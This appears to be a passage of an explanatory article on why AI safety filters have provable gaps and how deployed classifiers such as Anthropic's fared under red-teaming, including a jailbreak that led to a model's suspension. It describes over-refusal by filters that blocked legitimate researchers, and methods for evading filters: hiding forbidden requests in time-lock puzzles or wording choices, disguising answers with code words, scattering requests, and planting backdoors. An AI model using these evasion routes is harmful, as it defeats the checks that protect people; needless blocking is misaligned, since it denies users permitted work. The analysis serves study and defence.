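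The list is hard to obtain. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single program can produce a correct filter for every length limit it might be given. The list would also be enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, whereas the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The theorem doesn't rule out a short rule that gives the same results as the list. Whether an exact filter could run with a reasonable amount of computation is a separate question that needs other methods.

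The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a filter will be wrong in ordinary use. Even if there are infinitely many possible answers, some finite set accounts for more than 99.9% of use. A filter that passes the permitted answers in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one answer in 1,000. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy and any error rate above zero. Somebody would still have to correctly sort the answers in the set into permitted and forbidden, and for an undecidable policy no program can do that for every possible set.

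An experiment by Pérez-Acle suggests that ordinary cases can be much easier than the worst ones. The experiment used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% would eventually perform a forbidden action. Running each program for 128 steps exposed all of these unsafe programs, leaving aside those whose behaviour remained unresolved. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program among the shortest but missed 30.2% among the longest. Random programs differ from those that people request, so we can infer little about a real filter from these percentages, but they do show that an undecidable policy can be easy to apply in most cases.

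Amer and colleagues therefore advise that any policy that defines forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect be stated as a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary. A low average error rate does not protect against an attacker who keeps trying.

Exact enforcement is also possible when the harm is an action that a computer can intercept. A filter that reads the two-step program in advance has to predict whether A will finish. A monitor avoids this prediction by watching the program as it runs. It lets A run for any length of time and stops the program only if it then tries to open the safe. Such a monitor never interrupts a harmless program, because it acts only when a forbidden action is about to happen. Amer and colleagues prove that it is exact if the forbidden actions are on a fixed list and the monitor can detect every action and stop it before it takes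 effect.

This is most useful for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and operating other software. A company can put a monitor between the agent and the systems it controls. The method is much less useful for a model that answers questions. There the harmful action is providing the text, so the monitor must judge the text and faces the same problem as a filter. Some harmful programs also raise this problem, because they may do nothing more unusual than write a file whose contents are dangerous.

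A monitor can still intervene later if the reader's next step involves a system the monitor controls. For example, an alarm that locks a safe when a stranger touches the dial will stop a thief even if the assistant has told him the combination.

### Gödel's theorem and finite rulebooks

Two other papers use related mathematics to argue that rules for AI systems must have gaps. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws the broader conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The paper argues from Gödel's theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any set of rules, even if the model accepts only prompts of limited length.

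The proof relies on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but most texts of that length require a much longer one. Chaitin showed that any fixed system for checking proofs will fail to verify some true statements of the form "every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Vassilev takes $x$ to be a forbidden prompt and concludes that the checker has failed to verify something true about it.

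A checker that fails to determine how far a program can compress a prompt may still correctly identify the prompt as forbidden. For example, suppose a rule blocks every prompt containing the word "safe". Chaitin's result applies to the infinitely many prompts that contain this word, yet a simple search identifies every one. The algorithm in Vassilev's proof works through the forbidden prompts in order of length, which it could do only if it had a way to tell which prompts were forbidden. For prompts of limited length, the conclusion also conflicts with the fact that a list can identify any finite set exactly. The argument therefore doesn't establish that filters must fail.

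Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to keep searching for prompts that get through and to update the rules to cover them. A prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is sound and adds detail to the result of Amer and colleagues. It concerns a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper uses rulebooks in which every verdict comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of the step that opens it, and anyone can check this by running the program up to that step. There is no equivalent for harmless programs, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps may open it on the next. A rulebook can therefore cover exactly the programs that open the safe, but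 no rulebook can cover exactly the ones that never do.

Rules that protect secrets are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers a program that receives one of two secret memos and publishes a report, which must be the same for either memo. If the two versions of the report match so far, the program may still break the rule, because their next lines could differ. If one version is shorter, the program may have stopped, which would be a violation, or it may be about to add the missing lines. No complete rulebook exists for identifying either the programs that comply with this rule or those that violate it.

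Adding rules never lets a sound rulebook certify every harmless program. For any sound rulebook for programs that never open the safe, we can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would be wrong. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. This harmless program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks, and each needed fewer than 950 characters of extra code. Adding the omitted program to the rulebook creates a new rulebook, which omits another harmless program for the same reason.

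Pérez-Acle also examines programs that may run for only a limited number of steps, $T$. The gatekeeper can reach the right verdict on such a program by running it for $T$ steps in isolation. It cannot always reach the right verdict faster by reading the code instead, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. The verdict is then wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The seven that tried to save time were wrong at every limit, and only the one that ran the program for the full $T$ steps was always right.

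## A cryptographic limit on filters weaker than the model

An exact filter may exist but take too long to run. Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers went wrong when they tried to judge a program faster than it ran, and filters on language models can fail in a similar way. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise the requests that lead to harm. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical puzzle can't be solved quickly.

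### Why filters are cheaper than models

Filters add delay and cost to every request. More sophisticated safeguards are generally harder to defeat, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but they are also slower and more expensive. Developers therefore tend to use small filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same paper, gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-5 or Gemini.

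There is also a reason in principle for a filter to be weaker than the model. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, points out that if a filter could do everything the model can, the company could use the filter instead of the model it distrusts. Somebody would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes a moment to seal and a long, predictable time to open. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a random starting number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The key that opens the message is

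$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

To find it, the recipient squares $r$, keeps the remainder after dividing by $n$, squares that, and so on, $t$ times.

Take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 3$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. The ten squarings give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the key is 4. The sender knows the primes, so they can take a shortcut. They compute $(p-1)(q-1) = 60$ and divide $2^{10} = 1024$ by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. They then divide $3^4 = 81$ by 77, and the remainder is the key, again 4. In a real puzzle the primes are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from $n$. If $t$ is a billion, the recipient needs a billion squarings, while the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications.

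Extra computers don't help the recipient much, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but cryptographers have looked for decades without finding one. A large quantum computer could find the primes and break this version. Newer puzzles based on other problems may withstand quantum computers.

### Requests that a fast filter cannot tell apart

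Suppose the office assistant has a filter that reads each request, and the thief wants to ask for the combination without the filter noticing. A puzzle sent as a long string of digits would look suspicious, so in the proof the thief hides it in the wording of an ordinary request. Writing a message involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The message would look normal if coin flips decided these choices, and it looks just as normal if the puzzle's digits decide them, provided the digits look random. A reader who knows how the digits determine the choices can recover the digits from the wording.

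Ball and colleagues then construct a model, $M'$, around an ordinary model, $M$. $M'$ recovers the digits from each request and tries to open the puzzle. If it finds a forbidden request inside, it answers that request. Otherwise it answers the visible request as $M$ would, so the two models almost always behave identically on ordinary requests.

Let $t$ be roughly the number of steps the model can take for each token. The theorem states that, for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, any filter $F$ that takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps satisfies

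$$\left|\Pr[F \text{ passes a disguised request}] - \Pr[F \text{ passes an ordinary request}]\right| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get longer. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast filter treats disguised and ordinary requests differently.
2. The two differ only in whether a sealed message or coin flips settled the arbitrary choices, so the filter can tell a sealed message from random digits.
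3. It has then learned something about the puzzle in less time than the puzzle takes to open, which contradicts the assumption.

A fast filter that passes 99% of ordinary requests will therefore pass about 99% of the disguised ones. It can stop the disguised requests only by blocking nearly all the ordinary ones too.

A filter that rewrites requests instead of blocking them may still let forbidden ones through. Some developers mark their models' text with a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where the text came from. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark can survive a filter's edits, a forbidden request can survive them in the same way.

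The theorem does not give a value for $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't establish that a filter with, for example, a tenth of the model's computing power must fail. The limit also concerns the filter's running time rather than its size, so even a small filter could open the puzzle if it ran for long enough, and an enormous one could not if it had to decide almost at once.

### Answers that take longer to judge than to write

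$M'$ answers the hidden request in plain text, so a filter on answers could still catch it. Such filters work well when the forbidden content is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for a fixed list of secrets. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. Ball and colleagues accept that filters like this are trivial to build. Their second theorem covers harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer.

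A function $H$ represents harm by giving each answer a score, with zero for a harmless one. Neither the model nor the filter has access to $H$. The score reflects what happens when somebody uses the answer, and computing it may take far longer than the filter is allowed to run.

The theorem states that for every model $M$ there is a model $M'$, about as fast, and a measure of harm $H'$ such that $H'$ scores the answers of $M'$ as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the ordinary answers of $M$. This holds even if the filter reads the request as well as the answer and runs for longer than the model. $M'$ seals a message in a puzzle that is much quicker to make than to open, and $H'$ opens the puzzle and scores the message. If the model could seal in a second a message that takes a week to open, a filter that ran for a minute would do no better than one that ran for a second.

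In the encoding theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, the user had to know a code that the filter did not. Here the method can be public, and the user only needs more time than the filter has. For example, the assistant's remark about soup could hide the safe's combination in a form that takes a week to decode, and a thief who spent the week would get it.

The theorem shows that for some definitions of harm, every efficient filter fails. It does not start from a company's policy and show that nobody can enforce it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result in more general notation and makes clear that the construction replaces the measure of harm as well as the model. Ball and colleagues go further in their 2026 version, concluding that the only way to judge how harmful an answer is, ultimately, is to carry it out in the world. That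 is too strong as a general claim, since a filter can find a four-digit combination by reading the answer.

### What one unprotectable model proves

Both theorems prove that certain models exist, but not that GPT-5 or Claude is one of them. Marinov and Fitzgerald likewise note that $M'$ is a newly built wrapper around an honest model, and the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to attack. Some accounts are less careful. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests a result about every system, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites the theorems to support the claim that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm.

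Ball and colleagues reply that one bad model is enough for their purpose. A regulator who can't see inside a company's model needs a filter that works for any model, and a single exception shows that no such filter exists. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it is weaker when a company trained its own model and has no reason to think anybody built a puzzle-solver into it.

They also argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency platform on which people run programs that hold money. Some of these programs had a flaw that let an outsider call them again before they had finished the previous call. The flaw seemed a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a reason to take the theorems seriously, but it doesn't show how likely this particular weakness is, because people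 forget the contrived flaws that were never exploited. The Ethereum flaw was also an accident in programs already in use, whereas somebody would have to design $M'$.

The 2026 version adds a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreaks and two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the jailbreaks as written and between 66% and 88% when the researchers encoded them, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and at most 92% when encoded. These results show that filters can miss what a larger model could decode. They don't test the theorem, because the encodings were simple and a better filter could undo them quickly.

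The theorem on requests does not cover two kinds of filter. One is a probe that reads the model's internal calculations. Once $M'$ has opened the puzzle, the forbidden request is somewhere in those calculations, and a probe might detect it there without opening the puzzle itself. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly argues that, in real systems, such monitors can be harder to bypass than filters that see only text. However, access to the internals does not guarantee detection. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, and others, who argued that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers) in certain classes of model.

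The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, although Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might still find inputs that fool it. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model works with the attacker and the two share a secret key, no filter that runs in a feasible time can recognise their messages, even if the filter is more powerful than the model.

### Intelligence and judgment

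Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so developers can't ignore safety when building a powerful model and rely on a separate filter to decide what is acceptable. They apply this to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guard for more dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all.

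One possible answer is that judging requests is a different job from answering them, so a company could train a second copy of its model only to judge. This would perhaps double the running cost, but the theorem on requests would not apply. The 2026 version concludes more broadly that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. The theorem supports a narrower claim, because it concerns the time a filter spends on a request, not a company's research budget.

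Putting the judgment inside the model may not be enough either. In a follow-up study, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests so that a model had to decode them before answering. Ball and colleagues report that Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat answered the disguised requests and that the models' safety training failed to detect them, although the models had enough computing power to read them.

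### Training that lowers a probability without removing it

Safety training may leave a forbidden answer possible, however unlikely it becomes. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study what happens when developers combine such training with limited filters. The support of a model is the set of answers it could give with a probability above zero. Training is support-preserving if every answer $y$ to a request $x$ that was possible before is still possible afterwards:

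$$P(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(y \mid x) > 0.$$

A common way to describe safety training mathematically has this property. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward $R$, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P'(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}.$$

Suppose the untrained office assistant reveals the combination 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and training gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for revealing. The chance of revealing it falls to about one in 88,000 with $\beta = 10$ and about one in 1.9 billion with $\beta = 20$. The chance never reaches zero, because the exponential factor is never zero. Dutt and colleagues compare this with an ideal eliminator, which sets the probability of every harmful answer to exactly zero. A system that never selects a word below a set probability can also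 produce true zeros, but their definition excludes it.

Their first theorem is that harmful answers that were possible before support-preserving training remain possible after it. This follows almost directly from the definition and sets no minimum on their probability. They then add a filter that can query the model at most $q$ times per request and state that some fixed amount of harm, $c_q > 0$, always gets through.

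This can't be right as worded, because a filter that replaces every answer with "I am unable to answer" lets no harm through. It does hold if the filter must return one of $q$ answers that the model has written, since all of them might be harmful. But the minimum chance of harm can be tiny. If one answer in five is harmful and the filter chooses among 16 independent answers, the chance that all 16 are harmful is $0.2^{16}$, or about one in 150 billion. Another of the paper's theorems gives a minimum proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complicated the class of harmful answers is and $m$ is the number of queries. This minimum also falls towards zero as the filter makes more queries.

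The paper's experiments found much higher rates. The researchers sent several models adversarial requests, many about cybersecurity. The simplest filter collected up to 64 answers and chose the one that looked least risky.

| Model | Harmful with 1 query | With 16 | With 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

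Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero, though all three rates were still falling between 16 and 64 queries. Rates this high are more likely to come from models that gave harmful answers to some requests nearly every time, or from a filter that failed to detect harm when it had a better answer to choose, than from chance in which answers were sampled. Both the filter and the program that labelled the final answers relied mainly on keywords to detect risk, so the program may have counted some harmless answers as harmful. Dutt and colleagues therefore treat the figures as evidence of lasting risk in the systems they tested and do not claim that alignment is impossible.

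## Anthropic's classifiers and the record of deployed filters

Proofs can show that some filters must fail, but measuring how often a particular filter fails requires attacking it. Anthropic has published such tests for a family of filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. The first version was a research prototype in 2025. Anthropic changed the design in 2026 and based Claude Fable 5's filters on the new version.

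### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that begins with a written list of rules, the "constitution". The rules name forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content on nearby subjects, such as school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the rules on permitted content, the filter would block too many innocent questions.

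A language model then turns the rules into training examples:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that fall under each rule, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate the examples, paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model that has read descriptions of those techniques invents new attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text and train a request filter and an answer filter on the whole collection.

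To change the policy, the company edits the list and repeats the process.

The request filter is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. This addresses the weakness shown by the encoding theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, in which the filter receives only the answer, without the code.

After each token, the answer filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end the answer, however low the later ones would have been. The training therefore comes to score the filter on its highest estimate so far,

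$$\hat{p}_t = \max_{\tau \le t} p_\tau,$$

where $p_\tau$ is the estimate after token $\tau$. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, so the developers begin with the separate estimates and shift gradually.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. A grading program compared each answer with a checklist based on what the model wrote without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

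None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. No tester got more than six answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, even with all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is much less useful to a novice, who needs help with nearly every step of a long process. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. A real attacker could look up some of the missing steps elsewhere, so the protection is probably weaker than this figure suggests.

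The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer site, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built an improved version from smaller models, with a longer list of permitted content and a policy that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks that used techniques absent from the filters' training. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

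The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Nobody had yet shown that a single filter could withstand determined attackers while rarely refusing ordinary users.

The human testing also found a fault outside the filters. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the investigators traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the answer filter had flagged the response. A guarantee would also have to cover the software around the filters.

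### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing broke the 2025 design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer, innocent text, so that the request filter missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, so that the answer filter could not detect the harm without seeing the request. Disguising the answer also made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two suggests that an attacker could look for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

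The team replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request as the model writes. A remark about soup may look innocent by itself, but not after a request that sets up "soup" as a code word. The new filter needed about 50% more computing power than the two old filters together.

To save money, the next version worked in two stages. A small filter checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small filter were acceptable, because an alarm led only to a second check.

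The production version replaced the small filter with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal signals and requires very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate language model.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose that two answers from the office assistant both begin "The safe is beside the window". One continues "and holds the petty cash", and the other continues with the combination. Ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, although the opening is innocent. The team instead gave each position in the text a weight

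$$w_t \propto e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau},$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions that look harmless then count for little, and the probe learns mostly from the passage that gives the combination away. The averaging prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer.

When the probe flags an exchange, a separate filter examines it, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight. This pairing did better than two separate filters, apparently because the probe's results overlapped less with the filter's than two filters' results did with each other. The Swiss cheese argument for layered safeguards requires this kind of independence.

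Paid testers tried to get all four systems to answer eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious break if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Breaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
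|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two separate stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

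The last system uses much less computing power, which is easy to verify. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate of failure, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The team also changed the guarded model and some of the questions between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better tuning rather than from the new structure.

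### What hours of testing can show

The production system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. A simple model helps to interpret this number. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T},$$

which falls to 5% when $\lambda = 3/T$. With $T = 1{,}736$, the test gives good evidence against any rate above about one in 580 hours. One person working full time would reach 580 hours in under four months, so the result is compatible with a jailbreak that a patient attacker could find this year.

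The model wrongly treats every hour as equal. The 183 active testers in 2025 spent an average of about 26 hours each, while the one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop. A hundred people who each give up after 26 hours may never find it, despite spending 2,600 hours in total. But the testers had advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic told the 2025 group how the system worked and which of their answers had passed the halfway mark, whereas a novice would often be unable to judge whether an answer was correct.

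Breaking the filter takes skilled people a long time, which deters casual misuse and gives the company a chance to notice the attempts. But only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend that time, since one that took 100 hours to find may take minutes to copy.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the effort needed to jailbreak different companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. It also varied by subject, with requests about biological misuse taking about 5 hours to get through and other harmful requests about 10 minutes.

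More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In Davies' data, a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute attributed the differences mostly to how much work each company had put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may again reduce the effort needed to break them.

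### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a probe and a separate filter arranged as in the 2026 design. Earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, while the new ones also covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own applications, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

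Anthropic wrote at the launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible". Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic wrote that it expected the hacking safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", who attack systems to test them.

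The launch announcement also reported that an outside bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that nearly all of this work, about 100,000 attempts, was on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Those testers found two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after a block, and a serious attacker would want to do both.

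Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. Many of the tasks were simple and had innocent uses, so Anthropic did not regard the 5% as a significant weakness.

Skilled testers got further. Within a few hours, those at the UK institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale, and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing was hurried and the methods were new. Trajectory Labs, the firm that later tested Fable 5.1, needed five days to adapt an earlier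 method to the launch safeguards on Opus 4.8, and then used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm spent roughly five more days on the institute's automated technique without finding a universal jailbreak. These results fit Anthropic's forecast of several days fairly well, but they would contradict a promise that no forbidden answer ever appears.

Outsiders soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 as well. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic had replied to one researcher that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whether eliciting such information counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the policy forbids the subject itself or only help that makes someone more able to cause harm. Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would make such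 disputes easier to settle.

A different technique led to the US export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with an additional filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic already knew about the technique, that figure gives little indication of how well the filter will block new ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

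The filters also leave most of the usage policy to the model's own training. In Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, 96.94% of Fable 5's responses gave no help towards the harm with its filters switched on. Mythos 5, the same model without the filters, scored 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Strong protection against hacking and weapons is therefore not evidence of protection on the policy's other subjects. Even on weapons, protection is uneven across the industry. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns.

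### Who bears the false refusals

Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05%, because one session may contain many requests and the new filters covered far more subjects. Some of the interventions were correct, and Anthropic accepted the mistaken ones so it could release the model sooner.

These blocks are unevenly distributed, which an average doesn't show. If one request in 2,000 came from a virologist, and a filter blocked all of those and nothing else, the average block rate would be 0.05%, but the model would be useless to virologists. The published tests show a milder form of this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased false refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific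 requests more often than the separate filters did.

Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. The article summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, and a single press account can't show how much the block delayed the researchers' work. It does show that outbreak researchers are likely to run into biology filters, because they ask how a pathogen spreads and what makes it dangerous, as someone planning an outbreak would.

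Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the filter in August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the constitution with outside experts' advice, describing the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers gained little.

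Better rules may not help those researchers much, because the same work can be harmless or harmful. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A filter that blocked questions about isolating toxins would have obstructed those scientists, but allowing such questions would also help a poisoner. For these users, Anthropic has turned to checking who is asking. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it recently expanded the verification programmes through which their organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

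## The June 2026 order that suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. The US government then learned of a way past Fable's safeguards and restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic had switched both off for every customer by Friday night. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, so the dispute was about which failures a government should accept and how it should respond to the rest.

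### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

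David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, defended the order the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, which supports part of Sacks's account.

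Anthropic said in a statement that it received the order at 5:21 pm on June 12 and that the letter did not specify the national security concern. The company said the government had until then offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprints the statement.

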